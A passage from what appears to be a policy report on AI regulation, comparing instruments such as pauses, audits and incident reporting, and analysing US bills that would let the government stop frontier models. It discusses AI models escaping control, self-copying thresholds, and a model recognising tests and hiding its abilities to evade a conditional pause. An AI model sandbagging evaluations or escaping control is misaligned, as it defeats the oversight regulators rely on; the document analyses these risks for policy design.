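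Both theories depend on the activity staying where the regulator can reach it. A taxi service in San Francisco has to operate there, but a developer can train a model abroad and a fraudster can run one on a home computer.

### Four cases compared

The first five rows of the table describe the harms, and the last five give the likely effect of each instrument. A dagger marks an effect that somebody has at least partly measured, and the unmarked effects are based on reasoning.

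| | Loss of control over frontier AI | Biased hiring decisions | Driverless cars | Deceptive synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone reverse the harm? | Probably not | Partly, with compensation | Not deaths or serious injuries | Sometimes money, rarely humiliation |
| How soon does it show? | Perhaps too late | Only in statistics | At once | Often after the fake has spread |
| Can the victim trace it? | Probably, but too late to help | Rarely | Usually | Often not |
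| What do people lose if the activity stops? | Possibly very large benefits | Cheaper, faster screening | Safer travel in some cities | Mostly harmless creative uses |
| Can the activity leave? | Yes, with time and chips | Hardly | No | Easily |
| Pause | Gives researchers time, and rivals too | Human screeners decide again, and they discriminate too† | More injuries if average drivers replace safer cars† | Stops commercial tools but not downloaded models |
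| Human mandate | Slows automated research, but reviewers struggle to keep up† | Reviewers can pass on the software's bias† | An operator may prevent some crashes and cause others | Moderators can check only a small share of posts |
| Audit | Can test safeguards before a disaster | Can reveal gaps between groups, but few employers publish audits† | Can find faults before cars enter a new city | Shows how often platforms label AI content† |
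| Incident reporting | Can warn of escapes, but not of a sudden disaster | Little, because applicants rarely know | Has led to a recall and a software fix† | Can reveal new frauds if victims report them |
| Provenance | Almost nothing | At most tells applicants that the employer used software | Nothing | Makes people doubt labelled content, true or false† |

Eight of the 20 effects have a dagger, but only one of those is in the first column. It comes from software companies whose staff could not keep up with AI-written code. Governments therefore have the least evidence about the harm that would be hardest to undo. A dagger doesn't mean that the instrument works, since two of the three in the hiring column mark reasons to doubt a pause or a human mandate.

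For hiring, the best instrument is probably an audit by someone the employer does not choose, along with a rule that requires the employer to fix large gaps. The Gujarat experiment suggests that independent auditors could change what employers do, but it was about factories, so a city that tried this should also measure discrimination directly.

Incident reporting suits driverless cars because crashes are visible and the operator is easy to identify. Regulators can then stop only the use that went wrong, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets. Requiring a driver in every car would be hard to justify on safety grounds where the cars already crash less often than human drivers.

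Provenance labels are worth having for synthetic media if platforms display them. A bank that delays an unusual transfer may protect a victim of voice-cloning fraud better than any of the five instruments.

Only a pause, an audit or mandated human oversight can take effect before a loss of control occurs. Mandated human oversight of automated research also slows that research, even if the reviewers catch nothing. A pause on all frontier development has the greatest drawbacks, and an audit alone doesn't stop anything. The obvious response is to combine them, so that an audit or an incident triggers a pause that lasts until the developer passes a test.

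### Pausing on a condition

Another contributor to the 2023 debate between Belrose, Matthew Barnett and others argued for such a conditional pause. Regulators would set a threshold of danger, with some room for error, and developers would have to stop improving a model that reached it. They could continue once they had shown that the danger would not arise. One possible threshold was the ability to complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running unaided.

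The contributor preferred a conditional pause to an immediate pause on every model above a certain size, partly because safety researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause began. People would also have more experience of using AI, and clearer evidence of danger might persuade them to accept a longer pause. The contributor also thought a conditional pause would be easier to enact, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing, and many people who oppose a general pause agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system. Computing power could still build up during the pause and rivals could still catch up, but the contributor thought both problems were less serious than failing to stop a plausibly dangerous model.

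Later events give some support to the prediction about political will. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). But this is only a bill, and a critic in the 2023 debate had warned that laws and treaties take years to negotiate. The critic wanted governments to commit at once to a pause that would start two years later and last until a treaty replaced it. No government made that commitment, and the two years have passed.

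A milder version comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) proposes thresholds for AI that does AI research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, would write them with advice from companies and outside evaluators. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider moving its chips and researchers away from the dangerous work. Those chips and researchers could instead be used to serve customers, build applications such as biology tools, or work on safety and on defences against AI attacks.

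Fist and colleagues want any policy of this kind to meet five tests. It should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, do little damage if the danger turns out to be small, avoid penalising the most careful companies and countries, and not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Their proposal meets these tests partly because it is weak. Crossing a threshold only starts a discussion, and they do not think the evidence yet justifies carrying out such a plan. They think the main value of a plan is having it ready before an emergency, when frightened politicians might otherwise resort to something like a ban on data centres.

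The plan also depends on tools that are not ready. To enforce a narrow limit, inspectors would have to tell what a data centre is computing without seeing its secrets. Barely 50 people in the world work on this, by one optimistic count. Fist and colleagues warn that until the tools exist, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing", since a complete shutdown is much easier to check than a limit on one kind of research.

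### Three bills before Congress

Congress now has three major bills that would let the government stop a frontier model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the model | Who can stop it, and what they can stop | On what finding |
|---|---|---|---|
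| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Private verifiers | The government can block a model | That the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Private verifiers | The regulator can refuse release | None needed; the developer must first win approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block release or order an emergency halt | That the model is unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency that the danger is serious and immediate |

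Trahan's bill has changed several times. Under a draft from June, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Trahan's office, describes the July version, which had government-licensed verifiers and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Developers would have had to report serious incidents within 72 hours, even if the model was used only internally. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident in that version required no harm, but criticizes it for still letting the government act only on large events. Developers would therefore have had to report a near miss, but the government could not have ordered a pause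 in response.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would work like medicine licensing. It would put into law roughly what the Trump administration already does informally, as when it cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July, according to reporting that the Center for American Progress cites.

The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest, and is the only one of the three that deals directly with AI improving itself. CAISI could make a company set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs that go into them. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before the company used them internally, which matters because the models that escaped in 2026 were mostly unreleased. Developers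 would be liable when their models did something unintended that harmed third parties. As Shavell's comparison suggests, this liability would be most useful for harms the developer could afford to pay for.

### Limiting misuse of the power to stop

The June 2026 export-control order halted two of Anthropic's models on the basis of verbal evidence and a letter without details. A government that can stop a model for good reasons can also do so to punish a critic or help a favoured company, though the text of a law can make such misuse harder.

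A stated trigger is a test result or incident, specified in advance, that permits a stop. It requires officials to point to something that others can check. No list can include every danger, so the draft SAFE AI Act adds an emergency power for immediate danger. That power is the easiest part of the draft to abuse and needs the tightest limits.

The burden of proof decides what happens when nobody is sure. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so more than half of the resulting pauses are mistakes. If the regulator releases any flagged model that passes a second, equally good test, and the two tests' errors are unrelated, 81 safe models go free along with 16 dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does less than

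*81 / 16 ≈ 5*

times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A biased hiring tool might meet that condition. A model that could escape human control would not, so its developer should have to provide much stronger evidence than a second pass.

If a stop has an expiry date, the government has to justify it again to extend it. This works well when the harm is reversible, since little is lost if the stop lapses too early. When the harm is irreversible, a stop that ends automatically could end at the worst moment. Such a stop should instead end when the developer passes a published test, and the government should have to reconsider the test at fixed intervals. A safe model must be able to pass the test. If developers had to prove that a model could never deceive anyone, the pause could last for ever, as Matthew Barnett fears.

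An appeal lets a court correct a mistake or an abuse. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate talks in September about a bill that would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text. A quick ruling matters as much as the right to appeal, since the German court that found the Biblis shutdown unlawful ruled long after the plant could have reopened. Where the harm would be irreversible, the stop should stay in force during the appeal, which makes a quick hearing even more important.

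The government should publish its reasons for each stop and a review of it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Rival companies could then see whether the government treats them all alike, and researchers could learn how often its alarms were false. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process but gives no details of appeals, expiry dates or reviews.

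### Thresholds that fail or come too late

A developer can evade a conditional pause by training a model to do badly on the tests that trigger it, or by stopping just short of the threshold and combining several weaker models. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. The contributor who proposed conditional pauses in 2023 did not expect leading companies to cheat in the short term, because those companies cared at least somewhat about safety. That concern is a weak safeguard when a pause could make a company lose its lead.

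Using incidents as a second trigger would help, because a model that hides an ability during tests may still show it in use. If tests miss 20% of dangerous models and incident reports catch half of those in time, the two together miss 10%. Evaluators working inside the company would also be harder to fool than visiting ones, because they could see its internal results and how it uses its models.

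Timing is the harder problem. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every *d* months, and *t* months can pass between a test and an effective stop. To stop a model before it becomes dangerous, regulators have to set the threshold at no more than this fraction of the dangerous level:

*1 / 2^(t/d)*

If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and stopping the work takes six months, the threshold for a pause has to be about 35% of the dangerous level. If evaluators test constantly and can stop the work within a month, the threshold can be 84%. Faster testing and stopping therefore let developers do more before they have to pause.

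This margin of safety depends on steady growth. Fist and colleagues consider a future in which AI research produces jumps as large as the one from Anthropic's Mythos model every week or even every day. A threshold would then offer little protection, because a model could be well below it one day and far above it the next. A limit on the speed of growth, like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act, addresses that danger more directly, provided the regulator imposes it before the jumps begin.

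Most of the draft's measures may come too late, because they would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's March 2028 target for a fully automated AI researcher. During those four months, the government would have to rely mainly on the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders, which would be available almost immediately after the draft became law.
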